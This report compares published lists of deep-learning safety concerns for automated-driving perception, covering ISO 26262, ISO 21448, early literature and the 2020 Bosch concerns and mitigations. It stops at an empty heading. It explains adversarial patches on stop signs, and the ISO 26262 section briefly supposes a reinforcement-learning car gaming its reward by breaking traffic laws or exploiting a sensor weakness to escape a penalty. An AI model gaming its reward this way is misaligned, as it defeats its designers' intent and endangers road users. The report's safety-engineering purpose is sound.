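# Published lists of deep-learning safety concerns for automated-driving perception, compared

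## What a safety concern is and why perception networks get lists of them

An automated vehicle must keep track of the lanes, the free space around it, and nearby objects and their distances. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) supply the raw data, and a deep neural network, called a perception network, usually converts the data into objects, lanes or free space. The software that plans the vehicle's path works from this output, so if the network misses a pedestrian, the plan may not account for that person.

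Since 2020, car suppliers, researchers and standards bodies have published lists of the ways these networks can make driving unsafe. Their names for the items include "insufficiency", "risk factor" and "cause of error". The term "safety concern" comes from engineers at Bosch, the German car supplier. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) used it in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* for any underlying issue that may harm a system's safety. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, a follow-up with two of the same authors, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) narrowed it to the source of a weakness in the network.

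### How a network comes by its behaviour

Programmers write conventional software as explicit rules. This approach soon fails for perception, because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like in every posture, coat and light. Willers and colleagues say deep learning matters so much for driving because it works on problems that nobody can fully specify.

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, applies a non-linear function and passes on the result. A network that assigns every pixel of an image to a class such as road, person or vehicle takes in n × k numbers (n pixels with k values each) and outputs n × c numbers (a score for each of c classes at every pixel). For a two-megapixel colour image and twenty classes, that is six million input numbers and forty million output numbers. Abrecht and colleagues point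 out that the set of possible functions between such inputs and outputs is too vast to analyse exhaustively.

Training picks one function out of that set. Developers collect N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is a camera image, say, and yᵢ is the label, typically boxes that a human annotator has drawn around the objects. The network, with its weights θ, gives a probability for each possible label. Developers then look for weights that make this sum, the loss, as small as possible:

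L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ)

An example adds about 0.1 to the sum if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. An algorithm called gradient descent computes which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, changes each weight slightly in that direction, and repeats this many thousands of times.

Developers never specify during training that a stop sign is red or has eight sides. The network learns whatever correlations between pixels and labels help to lower the loss, and Willers and colleagues stress that these correlations have no semantic or causal content. If most stop signs in the data happen to stand in front of trees, the trees may contribute to the detection. Developers do choose the data, the loss and the architecture, but two networks with the same loss can still have entirely different weaknesses, none of them obvious.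 Abrecht and colleagues also call the lack of an explicit specification a virtue, because it makes networks usable for perception in the first place. Careful coding therefore can't remove the safety problem while keeping the usefulness.

Developers can describe in words a system's operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of road, weather, traffic, place and time of day in which it is designed to work. If a highway pilot's ODD includes only highways, its developers need not show that it works on mountain roads. But the network receives pixels, and a short description such as "rain at dusk" covers a practically infinite number of images, which no one can list.

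### ISO 26262 and ISO 21448

Car engineers already had a safety standard when neural networks arrived. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers functional safety, which ISO (2022) sums up as the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It divides malfunctions into random hardware failures and systematic failures. Random hardware failures happen when a part wears out or breaks, such as a memory cell that flips a bit. Systematic failures come from mistakes in design or programming, which are present in every car with the same software. Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they rate each hazard by its severity, how often the car is exposed to it and how well a driver could control it. The ratings combine into a level from A to D, which determines how strict the development and test methods must be. The standard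 is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe and that danger arises only when the system departs from it. It fits learned software badly because its software methods require a specification that engineers can check the code against.

A perception network can run correct code on sound hardware and still overlook a cyclist. ISO 21448 covers such cases under the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF. A preliminary version came out in 2019 and the full standard in June 2022. ISO's catalogue now lists *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) as "to be revised". SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a system with no broken parts. The weakness may be in the specification, as when developers never provided for an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a sensor's range is too short.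 ISO explicitly includes the functional insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in this standard. It acknowledges that a functional insufficiency could also be considered a systematic fault in the sense of the older standard, ISO 26262, but keeps the two standards separate because the remedies differ.

The two standards also differ in when the work ends. Under ISO 21448, engineers evaluate the hazardous scenarios they know of, and must then show that the remaining risk from scenarios nobody has thought of is acceptable. Once the cars are on the road, the manufacturer must keep watching for new hazardous scenarios. This is a more realistic requirement than a proof of correctness for a function that operates in an open world, but engineers still have to work out where to look for weaknesses they don't yet know about, and the lists are one source of guidance.

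### From concern to hazardous behaviour

The Bosch engineers put the safety concern at the start of the cause-and-effect model in ISO 21448. Abrecht and colleagues explain this with the example of a stop sign at a junction. The sign has an adversarial patch on it, a printed pattern that an attacker has computed to cause errors in a neural network. A human driver would see a stop sign with a sticker on it.

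The safety concern here is brittleness, which means that a network's output can change greatly when an image changes in ways that don't affect its meaning. Brittleness is a general trait of deep networks, and engineers know of it before they train one. In this detector it takes the form of a functional insufficiency, a weakness by which certain patterns on or near a stop sign suppress the detection. The car may stop at thousands of clean signs before it meets the patch, which is the triggering condition, the specific condition of the scene that activates the weakness. The detector's output then contains no stop sign. This wrong or missing output of a single element is the output insufficiency. The hazardous behaviour occurs at the level of the whole vehicle, which drives into the junction without stopping.

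Even then, harm occurs only if the scene also contains something that makes failing to stop dangerous, such as crossing traffic, and nobody can take control in time. A driver supervising an assistance system can still prevent harm by braking, but not if they have fallen asleep.

Whether a wrong output leads to hazardous behaviour depends on how the vehicle is built. ISO distinguishes a single-point functional insufficiency, which leads directly to hazardous behaviour once something triggers it, from a multiple-point one, which does so only in combination with weaknesses in other elements. If the car also has a map that shows the stop sign, and the planning software uses it, the patch alone may not cause hazardous behaviour. The detector has the same weakness with or without the map, so any claim that a network is safe or unsafe by itself should be treated with caution.

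The patch is a slightly odd example because it is a borderline case for ISO 21448, which excludes cybersecurity threats and leaves attacks on a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to a separate standard. Willers and colleagues explain that it still worries perception engineers because the attacker changes the street and never has to break into the vehicle, so one patch works on every passing car with a similar detector. Graffiti or a half-torn poster could trigger the same weakness without an attacker, and would clearly fall under ISO 21448.

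In the second case that Abrecht and colleagues describe, a car meets a road sign that orders it to stop, of a type that was missing from the training data. The concern is that the developers never trained the network on similar signs. The appearance of the sign is the triggering condition, and the failure to recognise it correctly is the output insufficiency. If the network mistakes the sign for another one that also means stop, the car still stops, so unlike in the first case, no hazardous behaviour follows.

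The case shows that the links hold only with some probability. A network may well give the right answer on an image unlike any in its training data, but a steady supply of such images makes wrong answers, and therefore hazardous behaviour, more likely. The case also reveals a problem in the middle of the model. Abrecht and colleagues name the concern, the trigger and the output for the unseen sign but no separate functional insufficiency, and it is not obvious what they would name apart from the network's poor generalisation to signs of that type. ISO's definition also counts a weakness as a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. Until engineers have established that, the weakness is a "potential" functional insufficiency. Confusion between two signs that both mean stop would stay in that category, although the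 same gap in the data might cause harm with a different sign.

Computer scientists had a similar model long before. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that grew out of committee work begun in 1980, distinguishes faults, errors and failures. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Faults can lie dormant until a particular input activates them. The resulting error then spreads, and when one component fails, its failure is an external fault for the next component.

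Much of this carries over. The detector's weakness corresponds to a dormant fault, and the patch to the input that activates it. The missed stop sign is a failure of the detector but, for the whole car, an error that redundancy may still compensate for. The attacker fits too, because Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system.

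The sequence fits a perception network less well at its start. A programmer who has tracked down a software fault can usually point to the line and correct it. The detector's weakness is spread over millions of weights, and no single weight is wrong, because no one specified what it should be. So the Bosch engineers went one step further back, to the conditions that produce such weaknesses, and listed those. How far back to go is a matter of judgement, as the word "adjudged" indicates. The missing road sign can be traced to a gap in the training data, the gap to a plan for collecting data, and the plan perhaps to a vague description of the ODD. The published lists do not all stop at the same point in this chain.

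### What a list is for

The lists are most directly useful in hazard analysis. ISO 21448 requires engineers to identify potential functional insufficiencies and the conditions that could trigger them, but a trained network has no readable code to inspect. For each concern on a list, engineers can ask what weakness it might leave in their own detector and which conditions in the ODD would expose it.

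Developers could instead start from wrong outputs and work backwards, but Abrecht and colleagues argue that this is not sufficient, because very different triggers can produce the same wrong output and call for different remedies. A network may miss a stop sign because of an adversarial patch or because the sign's design is unfamiliar. Adversarial training, which adds manipulated images to the training data, is a remedy for the patch but would probably do little for the unfamiliar sign. Abrecht and colleagues add that concerns can carry over from one project to the next, while mitigations, the measures that reduce a concern or its effects, usually need a concrete system and some adaptation. Concerns and mitigations also don't match one to one. For example, combining several sensors may help against adversarial patches, against detections that flicker from frame to frame, and with estimating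 how uncertain the network is.

A list can also be used to organize a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The argument is usually laid out as a tree, with the claim that the system is safe at the top, narrower claims below it, and test results and other evidence at the bottom. The list supplies the middle layer, with one branch for each concern and, under it, the evidence that the developers have dealt with it. Willers and colleagues had this in mind when they wrote that a release requires an argument that all safety-related concerns are "identified, understood and mitigated". The word "all" matters because if the list omits a concern, the tree will have no branch for it, and nothing in the tree will reveal the gap.

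A shared list of concerns also gives the system, data, machine-learning, test and safety engineers who develop a perception network a common reference, since they do not always mean the same thing by the same word. For a safety engineer, for example, "risk" combines how probable a harm is with how severe it would be. In machine learning it means the average loss over the data, in which every example normally counts the same, so mistaking a bus for a truck can add as much to the loss as mistaking a person for road. Abrecht and colleagues sort their concerns by source partly so that an organisation can assign each one to the team able to act on it.

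This report compares the two Bosch papers with several other documents. One is the catalogue of KI Absicherung (in English, Safe AI for Automated Driving), a publicly funded German project that used safety concerns to organise its safety argument. Other researchers, including Sämann, Schwalbe and Kuwajima, each with colleagues, published lists at about the same time. Two documents come from standards bodies: ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions of any industry, and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. The report also includes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning in aircraft as a contrast, because it sets objectives for developers to meet instead of listing concerns.

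| Document | Year | Publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Willers and colleagues | 2020 | Conference paper, Bosch authors |
| Sämann and colleagues; Schwalbe and colleagues; Kuwajima and colleagues | 2020 | Separate research papers |
| KI Absicherung catalogue | Project ran 2019–2022 | German research consortium |
| Abrecht and colleagues | 2024 | IEEE journal, Bosch authors |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | 2024 | ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission |
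| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | ISO |
| Guidance on machine learning | 2021, second issue 2024 | EASA |

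## Early attempts to fit machine learning to car safety standards, 2016 to 2020

Researchers began asking how learned software could meet car safety standards several years before the first of these lists came out, when ISO 21448 was still a draft. Some early papers examine which clauses of ISO 26262 fail for a neural network. Others work out which properties a network needs, or what can go wrong with it. The lists published since 2020 mostly deal with what can go wrong, but much of their content appears in this earlier work under other headings.

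### Why a low average loss is not enough

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016), written at IBM, starts from the mathematics of training and does not use safety standards. It defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty for outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about those probabilities, which could in principle be removed by learning more.

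Dividing the training loss by the number of examples, m, gives an average called the empirical risk. If the examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, this average approaches the true expected loss R(h) of the network h as m grows. Varshney gave four reasons why this is too little when people can get hurt:

- The examples may come from a different distribution, and developers may be unable to find out what the right one is.
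- Rare inputs may be missing from the data altogether. The network's answer to them then depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the model and its training.
- The theory concerns the long run, but a deployed system meets a finite number of cases and can do much worse on them than the expected loss suggests.
- The loss normally ignores the human cost of a mistake, which depends on the situation.

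A rare danger can have very little effect on the average training loss. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 out of a million training images show a person lying on the road, and that the network gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01 each time. Each of these images has a loss of about 4.6, so together they add less than 0.0005 to the average. Lowering the loss on all the other images by 0.001 would reduce the average about twice as much as labeling all 100 images correctly.

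Varshney's argument about finite numbers is weaker for cars. He was considering applications such as medical diagnosis, where a model makes few predictions and each one matters, and he contrasted them with large-scale, low-stakes uses such as choosing news stories. A perception network makes a huge number of predictions, some of them matters of life and death, so it fits neither group. The other three reasons apply fully to perception networks and recur in the Bosch list of 2020 as unrepresentative data, unknown behaviour in rare critical situations, and metrics that take too little account of safety.

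Varshney also mapped four general safety strategies onto machine learning. First, developers can choose interpretable models and exclude inputs with no causal link to the outcome. Second, they can build in a reserve by training for the worst case instead of the average. If θ is an unknown, such as how often pedestrians appear in use, they look for the model h that minimises max_θ (R(h, θ) − R*(θ)), where R(h, θ) is the risk of h and R*(θ) is the risk of the best model for that θ. Third, they can let the model decline to answer, so that a person decides. Fourth, they can add procedures such as audits.

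Letting a model decline to answer when it is unsure is least reliable on unfamiliar scenes. Models usually count as unsure when an input lies close to the boundary between two classes, but the distance to that boundary means very little where there were no training data. A driverless car may also have no person to hand the decision to. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) later extended the analysis to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.

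### Going through ISO 26262

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), at the University of Waterloo in Canada, looked for clauses in the ISO 26262 safety standard that do not work for machine learning. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, they found that machine learning affected two of the standard's ten parts, those on hazard analysis and software development.

ISO 26262 defined a hazard as a potential source of harm from malfunctioning behaviour. Salay and colleagues wanted a broader definition because drivers who overestimate an assistance system may stop monitoring it, and over time may lose the skill to step in, which can cause harm without any malfunction or misuse. Their other new hazards came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from a reward. A car might break traffic laws to arrive sooner, or exploit a sensor weakness so that it no longer registers how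 close it is to other cars and escapes the penalty. They traced these hazards to faults in the reward and thought the existing rules could handle them. Neither kind of hazard fits easily in a list of network weaknesses, because complacency is a problem of the driver and the whole system, and a perception network that learns from labelled images has no such reward to exploit.

Salay and colleagues also considered the faults a network can have that programmed software lacks, in its layout, learning algorithm or training set. They concluded that the existing failure analysis still applied, because all of these faults lead to the same kind of failure, a wrong output for some input. This conclusion holds for the consequences of a wrong output, but it doesn't help engineers choose a remedy, which is why Abrecht and colleagues later insisted on starting from the causes.

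The more serious gap concerns specifications. ISO 26262 follows the V model, in which engineers refine requirements step by step down to the code and then test each level against its specification. A training set can't replace the specification, because it doesn't define what should happen for inputs outside the set. Salay and colleagues proposed requiring only partial specifications for categories such as "pedestrian", which Spanfelner and colleagues (2012) had already called hard to specify. For example, a rule that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall could filter out some false detections. Salay and colleagues also advised against end-to-end learning, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, because it leaves no separate components to specify and check.

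They then assessed the software techniques that ISO 26262 recommends, counting 75 in all. Of these, 34 apply to single software units, the level at which they thought machine learning acceptable. About 40% of the 34 had no meaning for a trained component, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes. Others carried over unchanged, mainly black-box tests but also fault injection, which for a network can mean changing weights at random. The rest needed adapting, such as the walk-through, in which reviewers go through the code together.

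The remaining 60% offers limited reassurance, because the researchers classified the techniques themselves and counted a technique as usable if engineers could carry it out, however little confidence it gave them. Most of the highly recommended techniques that carried over directly also belonged to the lower risk levels.

In a longer report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), Salay and Czarnecki went through every requirement in the software part and counted 83 methods. That is eight more than the earlier count, which apparently left out the eight coding guidelines. They then estimated how many methods still apply when a component lacks a specification or when people can't interpret its implementation. They counted each recommended method once and each highly recommended method twice, and averaged the result over the four risk levels.

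| Condition | Usable verification methods | Usable testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable implementation | 50% | 52% |
| Specification, uninterpretable implementation | 26% | 97% |

Verification here means checking the design and code by review or analysis, and testing means running the software. A perception network usually lacks both a full specification and an interpretable implementation. Salay and Czarnecki gave no figure for networks that lack both, but the share of methods that still apply can't be higher than the lower number in each column. That leaves at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods.

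The main proposals were new process requirements. One would limit machine learning to functions that developers can't fully specify. They could program "detect obstacles within 10 metres" with lidar or radar, for example, but they can't fully specify "detect all pedestrians". Other requirements cover the data set and oblige developers to check why a test passed, since a network can give the right answer for the wrong reason. A short passage on training faults is closest to the later lists. It names differences between the training and operating environments, gradual change in the world, a loss function that neglects safety, and overfitting, which means learning accidental details of the training data.

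One conflict between the standard and machine learning is hard to resolve by adapting clauses. As Salay and Czarnecki read it, the standard treats every failed software test as serious but accepts a very low failure rate for hardware, because nobody can eliminate random failures. A trained network almost always fails some of its tests, so Swedish car engineers wondered whether they could treat misclassifications as hardware failures. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) reports on the workshops where they raised this idea. The analogy is imperfect because a network is likely to repeat its mistake in every car that meets the same scene, whereas a worn part fails at a random moment in one car.

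### Arguing from known weaknesses

In *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017) still considered ISO 26262 necessary for hardware and systematic faults, but they built the safety argument for the learned function from scratch. They drew the argument as a tree in the Goal Structuring Notation, which also shows the context and assumptions behind each claim. Their example was a network that detects objects in camera images so that a self-driving car can avoid collisions.

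The top claim was that the remaining risk from functional insufficiencies in object detection is acceptable. To test this, engineers need requirements of the form "locate persons from a distance X1, with a lateral accuracy X2, a false negative rate X3 and a false positive rate X4". Burton and colleagues left the values open because they can depend on the car's speed and on the other sensors' contributions. The argument also rested on assumptions, such as that the camera's resolution is high enough to detect a person at 100 metres.

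To support the top claim, they collected causes of insufficiencies from earlier papers, including Varshney's, and turned each into a positive claim.

| What can go wrong | Claim in the safety argument |
|---|---|
| Training data do not reflect the operating environment | The environment is well defined and reflected in the training data |
| The environment changes over time | The function is robust against distribution shift |
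| Adversarial examples cause confident errors | Behaviour is uniform over critical classes of situations |
| Training and in-car computing platforms differ | The function is robust against these differences |
| Another car model has a different lens or camera height | The function is robust against changes in its system context |

The argument is therefore expressed as properties the network needs, although these were found by asking what can go wrong. Restating possible failures as required properties loses some information. For example, uniform behaviour can break down for many reasons besides adversarial examples, and an engineer can't tell from the claim alone which of them to look for.

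For evidence, they suggested measuring training data coverage, visualising which parts of an image most influence the result, estimating the network's uncertainty, black-box testing, and checks while the car is driving, such as comparing detections with radar. They expected every claim to need more than one of these. They presented no results, and they said that the field still had to develop new verification techniques and show that they work. The paper was therefore a plan for a safety case, and its value lay in its structure, which is close to what Willers and colleagues later wanted from a list of concerns. By the time of a follow-up paper by Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), both Burton and Gauerhof worked at Bosch, where the 2020 list originated.

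### Asking practitioners and counting papers

The Waterloo and Bosch work relied on the judgement of a few specialists. Borg and colleagues wanted to know whether the industry saw the same problems. Their project, SMILE, brought together Swedish research institutes, Volvo companies and other firms. They held six workshops and reviewed the literature by snowballing, starting with 14 papers and reaching 64 by following the papers they cited and the papers that cited them. They surveyed 49 practitioners in summer 2017, of whom 20 worked mainly in the automotive industry and 14 in aerospace.

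"Safely Entering the Deep" (Borg et al., 2019) first tried to sort the challenges in the papers it reviewed under the five AI safety problems of Amodei and colleagues (2016), and the solutions under Varshney's four strategies. Neither scheme covered the material, so the review created seven categories of challenge: state-space explosion (too many possible inputs to test), robustness, systems engineering, transparency, requirements specification, test specification and adversarial attacks. These mix features of the network with difficulties in the engineers' work. Such a mixture is a natural result of asking what is hard about the work, but it makes the categories less useful for finding weaknesses in a particular detector.

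Twenty-nine of the 49 survey respondents rated robustness extremely important, the highest count for any challenge, while adversarial attacks seemed slightly less urgent than the rest. But workshop participants often used "robustness" to mean roughly "something you can trust", so the vote doesn't identify one technical problem. The researchers recruited respondents through their own network and LinkedIn groups, and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning. The survey is better evidence of what worried safety engineers in 2017 than of which weaknesses cause the most harm.

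The remedies proposed in academic papers were mostly formal proofs, control theory or probabilistic methods, while engineers had the most hope for simulated test cases. None of the published solutions addressed requirements specification or systems engineering. Borg and colleagues concluded that new standards were needed instead of patches to ISO 26262. They favoured a safety cage, a monitor that checks whether an input resembles the training data and, if it doesn't, switches to a fallback without machine learning.

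*Hardening of Artificial Neural Networks for Use in Safety-Critical Applications* (Adler, Akram and colleagues, 2019) used a stricter search. The team, mostly from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Germany, queried a database of peer-reviewed papers in September 2018 and found 885. Two people screened each one, mainly by title and abstract, and kept 185. The team couldn't obtain 28 of these, and reading the rest in full left 43. From the 43 they extracted ten recurring challenges and 54 methods for "hardening" a network, which means making the network itself fit for a safety-critical task.

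Adler and colleagues reported that methods existed for all ten challenges, whereas Borg and colleagues had found two categories with none. The two studies used different categories and papers, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Adler and colleagues also counted a method once a paper had proposed it, and they called for more work on the methods' maturity. They excluded systems with a separate safety channel because a network's errors are then no longer critical. That rule is consistent with studying hardening, but it leaves out the safety cage, the solution the Swedish engineers preferred. The Bosch engineers also paired problems with methods when they listed their concerns and mitigations in 2020.

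### What has changed in the standards

The Waterloo analyses refer to the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. The second edition, published in December 2018, extended the standard to trucks, buses and motorcycles but added no methods for trained networks. The percentages would need a recount for the new edition, though the mismatch between the standard and machine learning remains.

ISO 21448 has since addressed much of the complaint about hazards that occur without a malfunction, including those from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention. Its coverage is less clear for the gradual loss of driving skill, which Salay and colleagues distinguished from misuse. Salay and Czarnecki also objected that the standard's 2018 draft covered performance limits in hazard analysis and vehicle tests but set no requirements for developing the software. ISO addressed that need in 2024 with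 a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, an approach closer to the new standards Borg and colleagues had called for than to the Waterloo proposal to rewrite ISO 26262 clause by clause.

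## The nine concerns of 2020 and their expansion to fourteen

Willers and colleagues reviewed much of this early work and found most of it too general. Some papers only derived functional goals for a network. Adler and colleagues had matched hardening methods to challenges, but nobody had yet shown that the methods worked or that the list of challenges was valid. Willers and colleagues' Bosch paper, dated January 2020, lists nine safety concerns with their technical causes and discusses ten mitigation approaches, often with their limits. The German economics ministry funded part of the work through the KI Absicherung project.

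### What counted as a concern in 2020

The 2020 definition of a concern covers direct causes of functional insufficiencies and black-box traits that make a system's safety hard to assess, whether or not the system is unsafe.

The first kind of concern comes from how networks learn. A network has to approximate p(X, Y), the joint distribution of inputs and correct labels, which describes how often each combination occurs in the world. Nobody knows this distribution, so developers estimate it from a finite data set. The network gives wrong results where its approximation is too poor.

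The second kind comes from the high-dimensional spaces into which a network projects its inputs. A classifier divides its input space into regions that belong to different classes. Engineers know that these regions are non-convex, so a blend of two images from one region may fall outside it, but they mostly can't say what a region represents. A network could therefore give correct results on every image it ever processes and still raise a concern, because no one could show that its results would always be correct.

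### The nine concerns

SC-1 is that the data distribution does not approximate the real world well. The relevant distribution is over pixel values, but people can estimate it only through factors they can name, such as daylight, weather and the appearance of objects. They may miss factors that affect the network. The data may also contain too much or too little of some factor, or leave out small differences between cars, such as the exact angle of the camera.

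SC-2 is distributional shift over time. Even a perfectly trained network would face it, because the world keeps changing after development ends. For example, new vehicles with an unfamiliar appearance come onto the market.

SC-3 is incomprehensible behaviour. The network learns its own features, and people find these features and their connection to the output counterintuitive. Engineers therefore can't easily trace a wrong output to its cause. This makes it hard to use established safety methods such as fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of events that could cause it.

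SC-4 is unknown behaviour in rare critical situations. So many scenarios have a low probability that test drivers would need an impractical number of hours to meet them all by chance. Test results carry over to the road only if the training data, the test data and the inputs in use are independent samples from the same distribution, and adding rare scenes to the test data on purpose violates that condition. Engineers also can't easily predict which scenes are rare for the network, since it processes pixel values and not the meaning of a scene.

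SC-5 is unreliable confidence information. Ideally, a network would indicate when its output is untrustworthy, so that the car could rely more on another sensor, hand over to the driver or start an emergency manoeuvre. Most classifiers turn a score zᵢ for each class into a probability with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With two classes, a difference of 2 between the scores gives the higher one a probability of 0.88, and a difference of 10 gives it 0.99995. Many networks also use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Far from the training data, the scores of such a network change linearly and the differences between them usually keep growing, so the network can come arbitrarily close to full confidence on an input unlike anything it was trained on.

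SC-6 is brittleness. Under this heading, Willers and colleagues include sensitivity to noise, weather, and shifts and rotations of an object, as well as adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered to cause errors.

SC-7 is inadequate separation of test and training data. Cars record sequences in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and the cars often record in the same places. If similar frames end up in both sets, the test overestimates the network's performance. Developers can cause the same error by training until the results on the test set are good enough, because this optimises the network for that set.

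SC-8 is dependence on labelling quality. People usually draw the labels by hand, and developers use them for both training and testing. If annotators regularly left out half-hidden pedestrians, for example, the network could learn to ignore them, and the test would count the misses as correct.

SC-9 is insufficient consideration of safety in metrics. In the paper's example, a car with automatic emergency braking is travelling at 30 km/h and fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss almost certainly doesn't matter, but common metrics count it the same as missing someone directly in front of the car. Willers and colleagues conclude that such metrics inevitably make the network look less safe than it is, but they can also make it look safer. A network that detected every distant pedestrian but missed some nearby ones would get a better score than it deserved.

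### The ten mitigation approaches

The first approach, MA-1, is a well-justified data acquisition strategy. Developers first specify what the data should contain, including road types, weather, objects and sensor mounting tolerances, and check that the collected data contain these variations at the right frequencies. They then look for gaps in the raw data that their verbal description did not reveal. One way is to train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it, and sample systematically from the space of these lists.

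MA-2 is to make the network output reliable confidence information. Developers can correct the probabilities after training, or they can estimate how uncertain the network's weights are. In Monte Carlo dropout, they switch off random units and run the same image through the network several times, and the more the outputs differ, the less certain the network is. To check the result, engineers can sort n test predictions into bins by confidence. For each bin Bₘ, they compare the share of correct predictions, acc(Bₘ), with the average confidence, conf(Bₘ):

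ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

This is the expected calibration error. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any single bin. Both depend heavily on the number of bins. Suppose a detector makes 500 predictions with an average confidence of 0.9, of which 80% are correct, and 500 with an average confidence of 0.6, of which 70% are correct. With two bins, both errors are 0.1. With one bin, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so both errors are zero.

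MA-3 is the use of grey-box methods, which give a partial view into the network. Some highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and others make the network output attributes that people can interpret. These methods do not allow an analytical safety evaluation, and engineers would first have to show that the methods are trustworthy.

MA-4 deals with adversarial attacks. Developers specify a threat model, an assumption about what an attacker can do, and then choose a defence. Research threat models often allow changes δ to the pixels up to some budget ε, but an attacker who puts stickers on street furniture is more realistic for cars. Willers and colleagues report that attackers soon broke several defences, such as compressing the image first, and that only two were at least partly effective and somewhat accepted in the field. One is adversarial training, which minimises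 the loss on the worst allowed change to each image:

min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; θ)

One defence uses an algorithm that searches step by step for the worst perturbation δ and may not find it. The other calculates a guaranteed upper bound on the loss for any δ within the budget, but makes training considerably slower.

Testing, MA-5, has two parts. In MA-5a, engineers target known or predictable problems, for instance with a catalogue of critical situations for computer vision by Zendel and colleagues (2015). If they test on artificial images, they must also show that the results hold for real ones. MA-5b is random field testing, meant to find unpredicted problems. In MA-6, developers analyse intermediate test results, add data or change the network, and repeat. They also examine cases in which the network was right but very uncertain, since it may have been right by luck.

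Guidelines for dividing up the data (MA-7) keep neighbouring frames in the same set and can require test data from other days and places. Labelling guidelines (MA-8) come with checks that annotators follow them. MA-9 evaluates performance with respect to safety. It counts only relevant objects and gives more weight to an object that the network misses for several frames in a row than to one it misses in a single frame. In MA-10, continuous learning and updating, vehicles send unfamiliar data to a data centre, where developers train and validate a new version of the network before installing it in the cars. Willers and colleagues advise against letting the network learn in the car, where there is little computing power and little or no supervision.

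### Which mitigation goes with which concern

| Concern (2020) | Mitigation approaches |
|---|---|
| SC-1: data do not approximate the real world | MA-1, MA-2, MA-5, MA-6, MA-8 |
| SC-2: distributional shift over time | MA-2, MA-10 |
| SC-3: incomprehensible behaviour | MA-3 |
| SC-4: unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | MA-1, MA-2, MA-5, MA-6, MA-10 |
| SC-5: unreliable confidence information | MA-2, MA-3, MA-5 |
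| SC-6: brittleness | MA-2, MA-4, MA-5, MA-6, MA-10 |
| SC-7: inadequate separation of test and training data | MA-7 |
| SC-8: dependence on labelling quality | MA-8 |
| SC-9: insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | MA-9 |

Five of the 24 pairings involve confidence output (MA-2), which is a heavy reliance on one approach. SC-1, SC-2 and SC-4 all involve inputs that the training data represent poorly, and according to the paper's account of SC-5, confidence is least reliable far from the training data. If the confidence values are wrong in those cases, the arguments for several concerns weaken at the same time. Even good confidence values don't correct a wrong output. They help only if the rest of the car can act on the warning, for example by switching to another sensor.

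SC-3, SC-7, SC-8 and SC-9 have only one mitigation each, which is more worrying for some than for others. Separating data and checking labels depend on careful procedure, and a reviewer can check whether a team has followed its guidelines. The mitigation for incomprehensible behaviour is weaker, because the 2020 paper expects grey-box methods to give only partial insight.

The rows also depend on each other in ways the table does not show. Testing (MA-5) supports four concerns, but it gives useful results only if the test data are separate from the training data (SC-7), the labels are right (SC-8) and the metric reflects safety (SC-9). A failure in one of these three rows would therefore also undermine the rows with more mitigations.

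The text and the table differ in places. The text links testing to SC-1, SC-4 and SC-6, and the table adds SC-5. For the analysis of test results (MA-6), the text lists SC-4 and SC-6, and the table adds SC-1. For updating (MA-10), the text lists SC-2 and SC-4, and the table adds SC-6. These additions are reasonable, since engineers need test data to measure calibration, for example. The text also suggests links that the table lacks. The data strategy in MA-1 includes foreseeable changes such as sensor ageing, which belong to SC-2, and under MA-9 a network may miss a relevant object if its reported confidence, which depends on MA-2, is low. So the 24 pairings are better read as a summary of the discussion than as a complete map for a safety case.

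The table also doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. Willers and colleagues admit that this is an open question for every concern, and that the mitigation approaches differ greatly in maturity. Many involve parameters with no single correct value, and engineers often can't derive the threshold at which a measured value counts as safe. For example, a team that reduced expected calibration error to 0.03 would have no rule for deciding whether that was low enough. Willers and colleagues hoped that standardisation would produce such thresholds.

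### The revision of 2023 and 2024

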